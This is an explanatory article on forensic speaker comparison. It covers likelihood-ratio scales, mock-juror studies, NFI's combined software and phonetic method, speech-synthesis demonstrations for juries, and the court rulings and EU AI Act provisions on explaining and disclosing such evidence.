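A verbal scale assigns a phrase to each range of likelihood ratios. The Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI) sets out its scale in a note for readers of its reports, *Vakbijlage vergelijkend spraakonderzoek* (2016). Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, give another scale, based on a European guideline. In both, the phrase completes the sentence "The findings are … if the speakers are the same than if they are different":

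| Likelihood ratio | NFI's phrase, translated | Phrase based on the European guideline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | slightly more probable | slightly more probable |
| 10 to 100 | more probable | more probable |
| 100 to 1,000 | much more probable | appreciably more probable |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | much more probable | much more probable |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | very much more probable | far more probable |
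| Above 1,000,000 | extremely more probable | exceedingly more probable |

A result of 200 is therefore "much more probable" on one scale and only "appreciably more probable" on the other. NFI's phrase also covers a wide range of likelihood ratios. If the odds that the suspect was the caller were 1 to 1,000 before the voice evidence, a ratio of 150 raises the probability to 13%, and a ratio of 9,000 raises it to 90%. Yet ratios of 99 and 101, which are practically the same, get different phrases.

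The ranges are set by convention. According to *Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It*, scales became more conservative as DNA analysis produced much larger likelihood ratios. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* criticises organisations for using such phrases without studies to support them. It also cites a scale from outside forensic science on which "very strong evidence" begins at 30. In another version of the European scale, "very strong support" begins at 10,000.

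Voice evidence rarely reaches the top of these scales. When experts compare speech by ear, NFI expects them to report values above 10,000 rarely or never, because few statistics exist on how common particular speech features are. In practice, "much more probable" is therefore the strongest conclusion a court will get from this method. Jurors who hear only that phrase cannot know this and may wonder why the expert did not choose a stronger one.

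The phrase also depends on the alternative the laboratory considered. NFI's standard alternative is another speaker of the same sex with a similar language background. If the defence says the suspect's brother made the call, NFI needs to know before it starts, because it has to do the comparison differently.

### What happens when lay people hear the evidence

Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers that tested how people respond to numerical likelihood ratios, in some cases alongside other formats. Many of the experiments asked participants for the odds before and after they heard the expert's result. Dividing the second answer by the first gives the "effective" likelihood ratio, which is the weight the person gave the evidence. If someone gives odds of 1 to 100 before and 1 to 10 after, their effective likelihood ratio is 10, even if the expert said 200.

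Most people gave the evidence far less weight than the expert did. When the expert reported a likelihood ratio of a million, the median ratio people effectively used was often below 10. This happened with both numbers and phrases such as "extremely strong support". In a 2021 experiment, the expert's value was always equivalent to 100, but the median value people effectively used was below 10 in every format.

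This does not always mean that people misunderstood. Suppose a random person's DNA has a one in a million chance of matching, but a juror thinks that laboratories mix up samples and report a false match once in 1,000 cases. For that juror, a reported match is about 1,000 times more likely if the DNA is the suspect's than if it is someone else's, not a million times. However, the juror would have to expect such a mix-up in more than one case in ten to bring that figure below ten.

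People generally gave more weight to larger numbers, but they may have distinguished only roughly between them. In an experiment with five values, people responded similarly to 5 and 55, and gave higher but similar responses to 550, 5,500 and 550,000. Morrison and colleagues suspect a threshold somewhere between 100 and 450. If they are right, jurors would treat voice matches of 500 and 9,000 much the same. But the evidence for a threshold is limited, since most experiments compared only two values. *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (2023) cites a fingerprint study in which values from 10 to 100,000 made no significant difference.

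People can misread a verbal description of weak support as favouring the other side. In one experiment, 64% of people who read that the evidence gave "weak or limited support" to the prosecution treated it as evidence for the defence. The share fell to 32% when people also saw the whole verbal scale, and to 13% when they got a number instead of words.

Numbers seem more likely to prompt the prosecutor's fallacy, but estimates of how often it occurs depend heavily on the question. Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, tested 541 people online with DNA and shoeprint evidence and asked whether certain interpretations of it were correct. Bali and colleagues asked a similar question in 2021. Nance and Morris (2002) instead worked out from former jurors and members of a jury pool's own probability estimates whether they had made the mistake. Some participants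 received a random-match probability, the chance that a person picked at random would match, instead of a likelihood ratio:

| Experiment | Sign of the fallacy | Likelihood ratio | Random-match probability | Verbal support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and Newman | Accepted at least one fallacious statement | 86% | 78% | 26% |
| Bali and colleagues | Accepted a fallacious statement | 93% | 74% | 84% |
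| Nance and Morris | Gave an estimate that fitted the fallacy | 8% | 2% | Not tested |

Morrison and colleagues think that many people in the first two experiments may have accepted a sentence because it resembled the one they had just read. Professionals also make the mistake. In an older experiment with real court transcripts, criminal justice professionals accepted fallacious statements 15% of the time, compared with 69% for students of forensic medicine.

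### Does it help to explain the number?

William Thompson and colleagues tested this on voice evidence in an experiment published in 2025 and reviewed by Morrison and colleagues. Participants watched a video of an expert reporting a likelihood ratio of 30 or 3,000. Some also heard an explanation of what a likelihood ratio means and how to use it.

The researchers could not classify some answers because multiplying correctly and committing the fallacy can give the same result. For example, a person who starts at even odds would end at 3,000 to 1 either way. When the researchers set these answers aside, 7 of 232 people who heard the explanation used the likelihood ratio correctly, compared with 2 of 272 who did not hear it. The fallacy appeared in the answers of 13% of those who heard the explanation and 17% of those who did not. Neither difference is convincing evidence that the explanation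 worked.

The explanation may have been part of the problem. Its first example started from even odds, which may have taught people the mistake it was meant to prevent. It also used a likelihood ratio of 4, so participants had to apply the lesson to a different number. The review recommends using the case's own number and starting odds other than 1 to 1, as most rows of the table above do. But a table alone may not help much. When Nance and Morris gave people a conversion chart with a likelihood ratio of 25, the median effective values were between 4.1 and 5.4, no better than the 4.5 to 9.0 without the chart. Their chart used probabilities, and none of the reviewed studies tested one that used odds.

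Participants in the voice experiment gave the result more weight when they had a higher opinion of the expert and the method. In *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence* (2020), Garrett, Crozier and Grady found that people also have expectations about different types of evidence. They gave 897 mock jurors written testimony about a shop robbery, with either a fingerprint or a voice comparison as the only link to the defendant. The odds of a guilty vote were about seven times higher for the fingerprint. According to a 2020 summary by CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, information about error rates reduced guilty votes only when the expert had declared a fingerprint match outright. This information may have had little effect on the voice cases because jurors already doubted the comparison.

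The format of an expert's conclusion may matter less when people see more of the expert's work. *Current state*, a review of DNA evidence, reports that Bali and Martire (2025) gave people a full expert report and found no significant difference between conclusions expressed as numbers, verbal terms or a plain statement of a match. Other features of the report did affect how people judged it.

On average, jurors will probably give a strong voice match too little weight, while a minority may give it too much by committing the fallacy. An expert who stresses how strong 200 is may encourage the fallacy, but one who keeps warning against it may lead the other jurors to discount the evidence further. *Statistical theatre* (2026) proposes reforms in how experts, lawyers, judges and jurors handle statistical evidence, but the voice experiment is a reason to test any such reform before relying on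 it.

The 17 papers tested phrases such as "strong support", but none tested phrases like NFI's, which compare the probability of the findings under two hypotheses. Morrison and colleagues do not regard the tested phrases as likelihood ratios, because the phrases leave out the probability of the findings. They would use a number, with at most a phrase beside it. That seems the better choice for a calibrated result from software, since a court can turn a number into a phrase but not the reverse.

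### A note for the reader of a forensic report

An expert can also explain the method in writing, so that the court can return to it. In *How we use automatic speaker comparison in forensic practice* (2023), van der Vloed and Cambier-Langeveld describe how practitioners introduced software alongside phonetic analysis, and include an explanatory note originally written for readers of forensic reports. NFI publishes a note for the same kind of reader, *Vakbijlage Automatische sprekervergelijking* (2021), which explains the work in six steps:

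1. **Compare the recordings.** The software gives a score, usually between −5 and 5.
2. **Compare test speakers.** The laboratory selects recordings of known speakers to match the case. If the case involves two tapped calls in Dutch, with 30 and 45 seconds of speech, the test recordings are also tapped Dutch calls, cut to those lengths.
3. **Check the performance.** A graph shows the same-speaker and different-speaker curves. If they overlap too much, the laboratory reports that the material is unsuitable and does not use the software.
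4. **Interpret the score.** A line on the graph marks the case score, so the reader can see where it crosses each curve and where the likelihood ratio comes from.
5. **Check the choices.** The expert repeats the analysis with slightly different choices, such as fewer test speakers. If the results vary widely, the expert treats them with more caution.
6. **Combine the methods.** The expert weighs the software's result together with that of the human analysis.

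The graph is the best part because it shows a lay reader how a raw score becomes evidence. The fifth step also helps explain why a precise number can mislead. If the repeated analyses gave 120, 200 and 350, reporting "200" would overstate the laboratory's certainty, and NFI uses only the order of magnitude of such results.

The note describes the software's features as roughly the sound of the voice, independent of the exact words. This is a fair but simplified introduction, because in the experiments on VOCALISE, the program NFI used in 2021, performance depended on which speech sounds a recording contained. The note does not cover why two particular voices scored high.

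### Combining the software with a phonetician

In the human analysis, an expert listens to the recordings repeatedly and notes features such as accent, hoarseness, rhythm, habitual words and the pronunciation of individual sounds. Measurements of pitch or pauses can support what the expert hears. The expert then judges how unusual each similarity is. For example, using the Dutch article "de" where standard Dutch has "het" is less distinctive in a speaker of Moroccan Dutch than in other Dutch speakers.

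Where possible, a second expert does a blind test. The first expert prepares up to 20 fragments of about 20 seconds, without names or other clues, and includes some from other people on the calls. The second expert sorts them by speaker without knowing which come from the suspect. If this expert fails to separate the fragments known to come from other people, the court has good reason to doubt the rest of the sorting. Two experts then independently reach a final conclusion, and the report states any disagreement. A juror could understand this test without statistics, although 20 fragments are too few to measure an error rate precisely.

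NFI uses the software only alongside a human analysis, and only if it can test the software under the conditions of the case, according to its public page *Automatic Speaker Comparison*. It compares recordings from a single case to provide evidence and does not search a bank of voices for suspects, whereas Autocrime searches for leads.

NFI has no fixed formula for combining the two results. The experts consider how well the recordings suit each method, how closely the test recordings match the case, how familiar the phonetician is with the type of speech, and how thoroughly each method has been validated. They cannot multiply the results, because both may reflect the same feature, such as an unusually deep voice. A court therefore cannot recalculate the combined conclusion. It would help if the report also gave the two results separately, especially when they conflict. Van der Vloed and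 Cambier-Langeveld pay particular attention to such conflicts.

Combining human and software analysis could also give jurors a false explanation of the software's score. NFI's one-page graphic *Vergelijkend Spraakonderzoek door mens en machine* (2025) lists features that a human expert may notice, including a lisped *s*, a creaky voice and frequent "uhs". Jurors would understand these features easily and might assume that they also produced the score. The expert should tell them plainly that the features explain the phonetician's judgement and that the reasons for the software's score are unknown.

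### Letting jurors hear the embedding

*Using speech synthesis to explain automatic speaker recognition* (Brown, Kirchhübel and Cuthbert, 2023) proposes playing jurors an artificial voice so that they can hear what speaker recognition software captures. The paper is partly a response to R v Slade (2015), an English appeal case in which the judges wanted a jury to understand which aspects of the voices had contributed to a result.

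The method uses speech synthesis that can imitate a person from a few seconds of speech. A neural network converts the sample into a speaker embedding, as in speaker recognition. A synthesiser then combines the embedding with a written sentence, and a final program turns the result into sound. Jurors would hear the real person, then the imitation. The expert would explain that the imitation resembles the person because the embedding contains information about that person's voice.

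Earlier tests suggest the imitations can be good. Listeners in the developers' own test rated them between "moderately similar" and "very similar" to the real speakers. In a later public challenge, a speaker recognition system had an equal error rate of about 58% on these imitations, so it could not separate them from the people they imitated. A forensic phonetician judged 26% of the samples to be real human speech and could not confidently call the other 74% fake. The phonetician's result is less relevant here, because a voice can sound human without sounding like a particular person.

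Brown and colleagues compared real and synthesised speech from 48 speakers. They measured the first four formants, which are resonances of the vocal tract, averaged over longer stretches of speech. On their graphs, the values for real and synthesised speech were extremely close.

The graph for all 48 speakers is weak evidence for the proposal, however, because it pools everyone's values and would look just as good if the synthesiser had given each speaker somebody else's voice. The separate graphs for a Scottish man and a woman with a northern British accent are more relevant, but they cover only two people. Brown and colleagues did not test the idea on jurors. They suggest asking lay listeners whether the real and synthetic voices sound like the same person, and showing a prototype to legal professionals.

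### What the imitation might not explain

Some of what jurors would hear, such as timing and melody, comes from the synthesiser rather than the embedding. The synthesiser learned these details from other people's recordings. If the imitation lacks the speaker's Scottish accent, the embedding may have lost it, or the synthesiser may never have learned to produce it. The developers faced this problem because they had trained their embedding network on North American speakers, and most of the test speakers were British. An expert could feed the same embedding into two synthesisers. Any difference between the voices would have to come from the synthesisers, but a shared feature would not necessarily come from the embedding.

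The network inside the synthesis system may also differ from the one that produced the match. Networks trained differently for the same job can capture different information. The four generations of software described earlier made very different numbers of errors on the same men. For a fair demonstration, someone would have to train a synthesiser on embeddings from the forensic system itself, probably with its supplier's help. Even then, jurors would hear what the embedding contains, but not which parts of it raised the score in this case.

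The most serious risk is that a good imitation would impress jurors without informing them. They need to know whether the software can distinguish the suspect from other men with similar voices, and an imitation that sounds like him might also sound like his brother. The expert should therefore also play imitations of two men whom the software confuses. Researchers could test the effect by telling one group of mock jurors that the likelihood ratio is 3 and another that it is 3,000, and playing the imitation to only some jurors in each group. If hearing it raised both groups' confidence equally, it would be persuading jurors without helping them understand the strength of the evidence.

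The demonstration could also have the opposite effect. Once jurors have heard a computer imitate the suspect from a few seconds of speech, the defence could reasonably ask whether the intercepted call was also an imitation.

The expert must also choose what the artificial voice says. If it said "Tell Pavel to be in Brno at nine" in a voice very close to the suspect's, jurors might later remember the suspect saying it. A neutral sentence would demonstrate the embedding just as well.

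## What do courts and laws require to be explained or disclosed?

R v Slade, the English appeal that prompted the speech-synthesis proposal, involved a covert recording. The defence wanted to use results from a speaker recognition program called Batvox to show that the defendant was not the speaker. In 2015 the Court of Appeal declined to admit the results.

Robson and McDougall, in *Identification by voice 2*, report two reasons: the judges thought that nobody had tested the technology rigorously enough, and that how it worked had not been explained well enough. The judges also had the concern about juries that Brown and colleagues tried to address, and wanted jurors to understand how the similarities and differences between the voices had contributed to the result.

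The decision was limited in scope. The defence offered the results as fresh evidence, meaning evidence the trial jury had not heard, which has to be especially convincing. According to Robson and McDougall, the defence won the appeal on other grounds despite the exclusion. The judges also said they were not deciding whether such results might be admissible in future.

A post-hoc explanation could address only part of what troubled the judges, and it would not make up for a lack of testing. An expert could use a general account, such as NFI's six steps, to tell a jury how the program works. But the judges were interested in which aspects of the voices mattered, which is closer to asking for an explanation of one result. An expert could answer with a heatmap, but a barrister could then ask how anyone knows the heatmap is right, and studies that tested heatmaps have produced conflicting results.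 A readable design such as PhiNet would give a more direct answer if PhiNet itself had produced the result.

Brown and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no UK criminal court had yet used results from such software as evidence. Robson and McDougall also report no successful attempt to use them, in a follow-up to an article published in December 2023.

Laboratories in Germany, like NFI in the Netherlands, use automatic results in evidence alongside phonetic analysis. This shows what these laboratories consider good practice, but not that a German or Dutch court has decided how much explanation a single result needs.

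In England and Wales, the wider test for expert evidence is reliability. Morrison (2018), in *Admissibility of forensic voice comparison testimony in England and Wales*, cites court directions revised in 2015, under which expert evidence needs a "sufficiently reliable scientific basis". He finds that judges have reasoned inconsistently about voice comparison. He recommends that they ask whether the practitioner used data and methods suited to the case, and require proof of how well the system performs under similar conditions. These are a scientist's recommendations to the courts, and they do not address Slade's concern about what jurors can understand.

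### What courts accept from a human expert

Voice evidence in UK trials usually comes from an expert who listens to the recordings and measures the sound. In R v O'Doherty (2002), an expert had said it was "highly probable" that the defendant was the person who called an ambulance service. The Court of Appeal in Northern Ireland overturned his conviction. It said that no prosecution should rely on an expert who had only listened to the recordings, and that the expert should also measure the sound, including the formants.

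The judges had heard that listening mainly reveals a speaker's accent, whereas measurements can also reflect the individual's throat and mouth. They allowed three exceptions: when the question is which member of a known group said which words, when the speaker has rare characteristics, and when the dispute is about accent or dialect. The Court of Appeal in England and Wales later declined to go as far.

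O'Doherty is unusual because it requires the expert to do a particular kind of analysis. A speaker embedding may reflect formants, but it doesn't measure them separately. A Northern Irish laboratory using software would therefore be wise to measure formants as well. A post-hoc explanation that vowels had raised the score would be a poor substitute for those measurements.

A more recent Northern Irish case shows how a defendant benefits when the expert's steps are visible. In *The King v Darren Gleeson*, the trial judge, Colton (2023), ruled on covert recordings of two meetings in Newry. The forensic firm J P French Associates had found "strong support" for the proposition that the defendant was one of the speakers. The parties disputed only this identification, not whether the recordings were authentic or what the speakers had said.

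The defence's expert challenged the vowel measurements, arguing that the firm had sorted the vowels of a Dublin accent by the system of Standard British English. Because the vowels of one accent do not map predictably onto those of another, measurements grouped under one vowel might have come from two. The firm replied that it had allowed for such differences. It also repeated part of the analysis for the vowels in words like "north", "force" and "thought", and reported that the values still aligned.

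Colton decided that this dispute affected how much weight the evidence deserved, not whether he could admit it. He added that a jury could deal with the dispute if the judge gave suitable warnings.

The defence could name a step it thought was wrong, and the other side could redo that step. An ordinary speaker embedding would not allow this. But in R v Fitzsimmons (2022), an earlier case about the same firm's methods, the judge noted that no database of Northern Irish speech existed. Without one, nobody can calculate how many other men from the region would have similar vowels, however clearly the expert explains the measurements. Software tested on suitable recordings could supply that kind of figure.

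### Where the known voice came from

The firm first compared the covert recordings with police interviews that the defendant had given in 2002 about a different matter. Colton excluded any conclusions that relied on those interviews. The police had warned the defendant that his words might become evidence, but not that they might keep his voice as a sample and use it many years later. The judge reasoned that if this were lawful, solicitors would have to warn every client, and some suspects might stay silent as a result. Parliament or ministers could create rules for storing voices as the police store fingerprints, but he found no such rules for interview tapes.

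He took a different view of the defendant's recorded phone calls from prison, which the firm had used for a second comparison after the arrest. The recordings were authentic, and he saw no unfairness in using them, even if someone had obtained them unlawfully.

This objection could apply to the call about Pavel and Brno, which the laboratory compared with a police interview. It might not arise if the interview concerned the same investigation. If the interview came from an old case, a Northern Irish court could exclude the comparison even if the likelihood ratio was well calibrated. The ruling is by a trial judge and does not bind courts elsewhere, but it is a good reason to store the origin of every enrolled voice with the sample. The explanation methods described earlier would not reveal this problem, because the sound of a recording does not show which case it came from.

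### What the expert already knew

In Fitzsimmons, the judge excluded the firm's conclusions about who had said what. The police had given the experts a transcript that already named the speaker of each sentence. Officers and experts had also met to listen to an enhanced recording and discuss who was speaking. One voice sample attributed to a defendant later turned out to be another man's. The firm then had a second expert redo the analysis, but she received the same transcript, including the names.

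The judge was satisfied that the experts had done the acoustic work that O'Doherty required, but he excluded their conclusions because of a real risk that the police's views had influenced them. He suggested that in future police should send the recordings and samples, perhaps with a transcript, but without the speakers' names.

The defence in Gleeson raised the same objection. It also argued that the firm had first helped the police with an intelligence assessment and had then been asked to "elevate" that work into evidence for the trial. The assessment did not concern this defendant. According to police notes, officers were present during some of the early analysis, but one of the experts told the court that the notes were wrong.

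A tool like Autocrime could create this problem without anyone intending it. Every passage in its transcripts has a speaker label. If an investigator sends a transcript to a practitioner and asks for a comparison fit for court, the practitioner knows from the start which answer the police expect. The labels could influence which passages the practitioner keeps, which recordings they consider suitable for comparison and how they interpret a borderline result, though they would not change how a score is calculated.

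The simplest precaution is to remove the labels before the file leaves the police. The guidance from England's Forensic Science Regulator that Colton quotes goes further, recommending that analysts receive only the information they need at each stage and that a reviewer record a conclusion before learning the first expert's. If practitioners change a finding after seeing the reference material, they should document the change and the reason for it.

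In R v Flynn (2008), the English Court of Appeal set out similar requirements for police officers who recognise a voice. They should record how long they have spent with the suspect and when they compiled the transcript, and they should not see another officer's annotations first. A court may therefore need a record of how the match was made as well as an explanation of it, because a heatmap would look the same whether or not the practitioner knew whom the police suspected.

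### The American test

In US federal courts, the judge may hold a hearing without the jury to decide whether an expert's method is valid enough for the testimony to be admitted. Lawyers call this a Daubert hearing, after a 1993 Supreme Court case. Morrison and Thompson's *Assessing the Admissibility of a New Generation of Forensic Voice Comparison Testimony* describes how courts have treated voice evidence.

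Most of the older evidence came from voiceprinting, usually done by examiners who also listened to the recordings. In published rulings from 1967 to 1999, courts admitted such evidence 22 times and excluded it 15 times. Scientists had criticised the method almost from the start. After a critical report by the National Research Council in 1979, the FBI stopped using it in court but continued to use it in investigations until 2011, although keeping the discredited method out of court did not make its leads reliable. The FBI then switched to automatic systems, again only for investigations.

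In United States v Angleton (2003), the defence wanted to introduce a comparison based on spectrograms. The judge excluded it because scientists did not widely accept the technique, and because its error rates were unknown and varied with the conditions. Morrison and Thompson know of no reported case since then in which this method survived a Daubert challenge. An examiner could explain every result by showing a jury two spectrograms and pointing to the shapes that seemed to match, but these visible reasons did not make the method admissible.

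A court in New York nearly ruled on automatic speaker recognition in United States v Ahmed, a terrorism prosecution. In April 2015 the prosecution offered testimony from a practitioner who had used speaker recognition software together with listening and acoustic measurements. The court held an extensive hearing, but the case ended in a negotiated plea before the judge ruled. Ahmed therefore sets no precedent for admitting or excluding the software, though lawyers may raise the same arguments again. Morrison advised one of the defendants.

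Some judges have excluded voice experts for a different reason. In United States v Arce-Lopez (2013), the court found that jurors were "perfectly well-equipped" to compare the voices themselves. Morrison and Thompson call that confidence misplaced, and listening experiments by Basu and colleagues support them. English courts also let jurors compare a recording with a defendant they have heard speak. In Khan (2023), the Court of Appeal declined to forbid this and relied on a clear direction from the judge. Robson and McDougall consider the practice unsafe, citing research in which people made more wrong identifications when they heard a poor recording first and then a clear one.

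Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs these hearings. The party offering the expert must show that the testimony will help the jury, that it rests on sufficient facts or data, that the methods are reliable, and that the expert has applied them reliably to the case. The rule doesn't mention explaining how a program reached a particular result.

A post-hoc explanation could help with the last requirement. If blanking out a ringing tone leaves the score unchanged, the expert has some evidence that the tone did not produce the match. But such an explanation could not establish that the method is reliable in general, because even a convincing explanation of one match does not provide an error rate. If the expert presented a heatmap to the jury as evidence in its own right, the other side could also demand proof that the heatmap method was reliable, which would be hard to provide for speaker recognition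 at present.

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so it does not cover a program's output when a party offers it without an expert. A proposed Rule 707, which the federal judiciary published for comment in August 2025, would apply the same reliability requirements to such output, but would exempt simple scientific instruments. Under the normal timetable, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

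The proposal would matter most if a prosecutor tried to show a jury an Autocrime graph through the testimony of the officer who ran the search. The officer might be able to describe the screen but not the software's test results. Under Rule 707, the prosecution would have to prove that the software was reliable for that use, and the published accuracy figures from role-played calls would be weak evidence of that. A likelihood ratio presented by a forensic practitioner would still fall under Rule 702.

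### Code, test results and reasons

Defendants who ask how a program reached its result often ask for its source code, and American courts have disagreed about whether to grant these requests. The best-known disputes concern TrueAllele, a commercial program that interprets mixed DNA samples.

In People v Superior Court (Chubbs) (2015), a Californian appeal court refused to order disclosure of the program's code, which the company regarded as a trade secret. The court held that the defendant had not shown that he needed the code to test the program's reliability. In State v Pickett (2021), a New Jersey appeal court ordered access to the code under conditions that protected the company's secrets. The court thought that an independent review of the code could help determine whether the program was reliable enough for its results to be admitted.

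Both courts were deciding how a defendant could test a program. Neither order would have given him an account, in ordinary language, of why the program favoured one conclusion in his case. The distinction is sharper for speaker recognition, because an order for "source code" might not cover the numbers that the network learned in training. A defence lawyer should ask for each item separately:

| Material | What a defence expert could check | What would remain unknown |
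|---|---|---|
| Source code | Programming errors, and how the program applies its settings | How the trained network responds to a particular voice |
| Trained network, or permission to run it | Whether the result can be repeated, and how it changes with a different recording | What the individual numbers in an embedding stand for |
| Test recordings and their scores | Whether the tests resemble the case, and whether the likelihood ratio was calculated correctly | Why the recordings in the case scored as they did |
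| Error rates and Cllr | How well the system performs on average | Whether this match is one of its errors |
| Explanation of the result | Which passages or features seem to have raised the score | How many other people would score as high |

For most voice cases, the third row is probably the most valuable. Suppose the laboratory reports a likelihood ratio of 200 based on test calls between landlines, but the call in the case came from a moving car. A defence expert with the test recordings could notice this difference, which reading the code would not reveal, and recalculate the ratio using mobile calls instead. If the new ratio were 15, the court would have a specific reason to give the match less weight.

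Next, permission to run the program would let the defence make its own post-hoc explanation by blanking out passages, rather than rely on one the prosecution chose. The defence could also compare a sample from the suspect's brother, if he agreed to give one. A supplier could allow this on a secure computer without revealing its code.

### When a court presumes that the computer worked

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, a party relying on a computer record in a criminal trial had to prove that the computer was working properly, but Parliament repealed that requirement. Under the present rule, a defendant may need information about the system to challenge it, but may not have enough evidence of a fault to get that information.

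The presumption drew heavy criticism after the Post Office scandal, in which courts convicted sub-postmasters of theft and false accounting using evidence from faulty accounting software. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on how criminal courts should treat evidence produced by software.

The presumption that a computer was working properly does not establish that a voice match is reliable. Speaker recognition software can run as its programmers intended and still give a misleading likelihood ratio because the laboratory calibrated it on unsuitable recordings. A log showing that the computer did not crash would not rule this out. The requirement for a reliable scientific basis is therefore more important than the presumption when an expert presents the result. The presumption could matter more for routine records around the match, such as the time of a call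 or the list of changes officers made to a cluster.

### Which tools count as high-risk in the European Union?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the companies that supply AI systems and the bodies that use them, but leaves national courts to decide what evidence to admit. Its strictest duties for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, and a voice tool's classification may depend on how the police use it.

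The Act lists remote biometric identification as high-risk. Remote biometric identification means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. An Autocrime search that compares a tapped call with a store of known voices appears to fit this definition.

**Comparing two recordings.** The list of high-risk systems excludes those that only verify a person's claimed identity, such as a bank's voice check. A forensic comparison doesn't fit that exclusion well, because the suspect usually denies being the speaker, but it doesn't search a database either. It may be high-risk under a separate entry for systems that police use, or that others use on their behalf, to evaluate the reliability of evidence. Zocholl and colleagues suggest that the Act's explanation requirements may apply, for example, to assessing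 forensic evidence in a drug-trafficking case. However, a likelihood ratio arguably measures the strength of evidence and not its reliability, so the classification of one-to-one comparison is less certain than that of a database search.

**Marking names in a transcript.** The Act's list has no separate entry for named entity recognition. The Act also exempts some systems in the listed areas if they only perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task and pose no significant risk. The exemption does not cover profiling, which means automatically evaluating things about a person. Highlighting the name "Pavel" in a transcript is probably not profiling, but a network graph that ranks people by influence might be.

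Under the text adopted in 2024, most of the high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems on this list, so police forces may need to check which date now applies to their tool.

### Interpreting the output

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can interpret its output correctly, for instance with the "interpretation tools and methods available". They should also be aware of automation bias. Its wording does not require a supplier to show which features of two voices produced a score. Showing test results beside the score, as suggested earlier, might help an officer understand it better than showing those features would.

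A heatmap can mislead an officer as well as help, so a supplier that relies on heatmaps to satisfy Article 14 should test whether officers read them correctly.

As a further safeguard for remote biometric identification, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can exempt the police where it considers this disproportionate. With voices, the safeguard's value depends on how these people check the match. It would add little if two untrained officers each played the recordings and agreed that the speaker sounded the same. One person could instead check the recordings for other voices and noise, while the other looked for location data or another call.

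The Act also bars police from making a decision with adverse legal effects solely because such a system has identified someone in recorded material. An officer who wants to arrest someone after a database search therefore needs evidence besides the match. A plausible explanation of the match is not additional evidence, because it comes from the same recording and software.

### Explaining a decision to the person affected

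Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a listed high-risk system's role in a decision and of the main elements of that decision. The right applies when a public body or company bases the decision on the system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

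The right concerns the decision, not just the software's calculation. If the police stopped someone after a voice match, they might usefully tell him that the software had linked his voice to two calls, that the link narrowly passed the threshold, that an officer found his phone near the place mentioned, and that a senior officer then approved the stop. A list of the vowels that most influenced the match would leave out most of this. Such a list might form part of the answer if he disputed the match, but only if the police could say how far they trusted it.

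EU and national law can restrict this right. Police will often argue that telling someone about a wiretap would ruin an investigation, and national law may support that argument. The right is therefore likely to help most after an arrest or another measure that the person knows about. If the police record the software's role only when someone asks, months after the decision, they may no longer be able to establish which threshold, enrolled voices or software version they used.

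EU rules on automated decisions can also apply when a human formally makes the decision. Zocholl and colleagues, citing European Court of Justice judgment C-634/21, say the law may treat an AI suggestion as an automated decision if people add very little to it. That case concerned credit scores under the General Data Protection Regulation. A separate directive covers police data, so the judgment does not directly settle how the law treats a voice match. Still, a police force that relied on human review would be in a stronger position if its records showed that officers sometimes rejected matches, and why.

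## Is testing a system enough, without an explanation of how it works?

Under American and English rules on expert evidence, courts assess whether a method is reliable, but the judges in Slade also wanted jurors to understand what had produced the result. Forensic scientists disagree about whether they have a duty to show a court that a method is reliable and also explain how it produced its result. Much of their argument concerns a set of interviews in the United States.

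For *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science* (2022), Swofford and Champod interviewed laboratory managers, prosecutors, defence lawyers, judges and academics, three of each, in late 2021. The interviews dealt mainly with fingerprints and similar evidence, not voices. Their earlier paper, *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* (2021), proposed a strategy for bringing software into laboratories, so they were not hostile to it.

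One question was about machine learning. It told the interviewees that such algorithms are often "black boxes" even to their developers, whether or not the source code is available, and asked what they thought of using them for court purposes. The answers that Swofford and Champod report differ widely:

- **Laboratory managers** were mostly content if tests showed good performance. One said he could test a black box and show that it was fit for purpose.
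- **Prosecutors** expected courts to admit the results, but one wondered whom to call as a witness to explain the system.
- **Defence lawyers** wanted openness and independent oversight. One said that nobody should use a machine in criminal court without knowing exactly how and why it works.
- **Judges** were wary. One distrusted any claim that X causes Y when nobody could say why, and another would exclude the evidence if the defence could not learn how the system was designed.
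- **Academics** normally saw testing as the key to trusting an algorithm, but doubted that it could find the limits of a system nobody understood. One thought the tests would have to be impractically broad, because nobody knows in advance where such a system will fail.

Swofford and Champod acknowledge that fifteen people cannot represent their professions. The academics' doubt still needs an answer, because it concerns whether testing can work at all.

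### "The opacity myth" and the replies

In *The opacity myth*, Morrison, Basu and colleagues (2022) object that the question is leading and its premise is false. They develop forensic systems, including E3, which outperformed every individual listener in the courtroom experiments, and they say they understand how their methods work.

They argue that developers can describe such a system exactly and share its software and data, and that other people can test it. An expert's judgement from experience is harder to inspect, and laboratories seldom test it. Jurors are unlikely to understand the mathematics, but courts call expert witnesses because jurors lack specialist knowledge. An expert should therefore use the best method available, even if another is easier to explain. On this view, jurors need to know whether someone has tested the system under conditions sufficiently like those of the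 case, and whether it worked well enough. *The opacity myth* adds that neither the American rules nor the English directions list explainability among the considerations for admitting expert evidence.

Swofford and Champod answered the same year in *Machine learning algorithms in forensic science* (2022). Brown and colleagues then discussed the dispute in their paper on playing jurors a synthetic voice. They doubted that a neutral question would have changed the answers much, given the respondents' jobs. They also pointed out that rules of evidence decide what a court admits, and that the law of England and Wales has emphasised explainability as well as testing.

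The interviews give Brown and colleagues some support. When asked a separate question about trusting algorithms in general, all the judges and defence lawyers asked for access to the source code. But the laboratory managers stayed fairly relaxed even after hearing the words "black boxes". The wording didn't dictate the answers, although it may have made everyone more cautious. Researchers could test this by asking half of a larger group a neutral version of the question.

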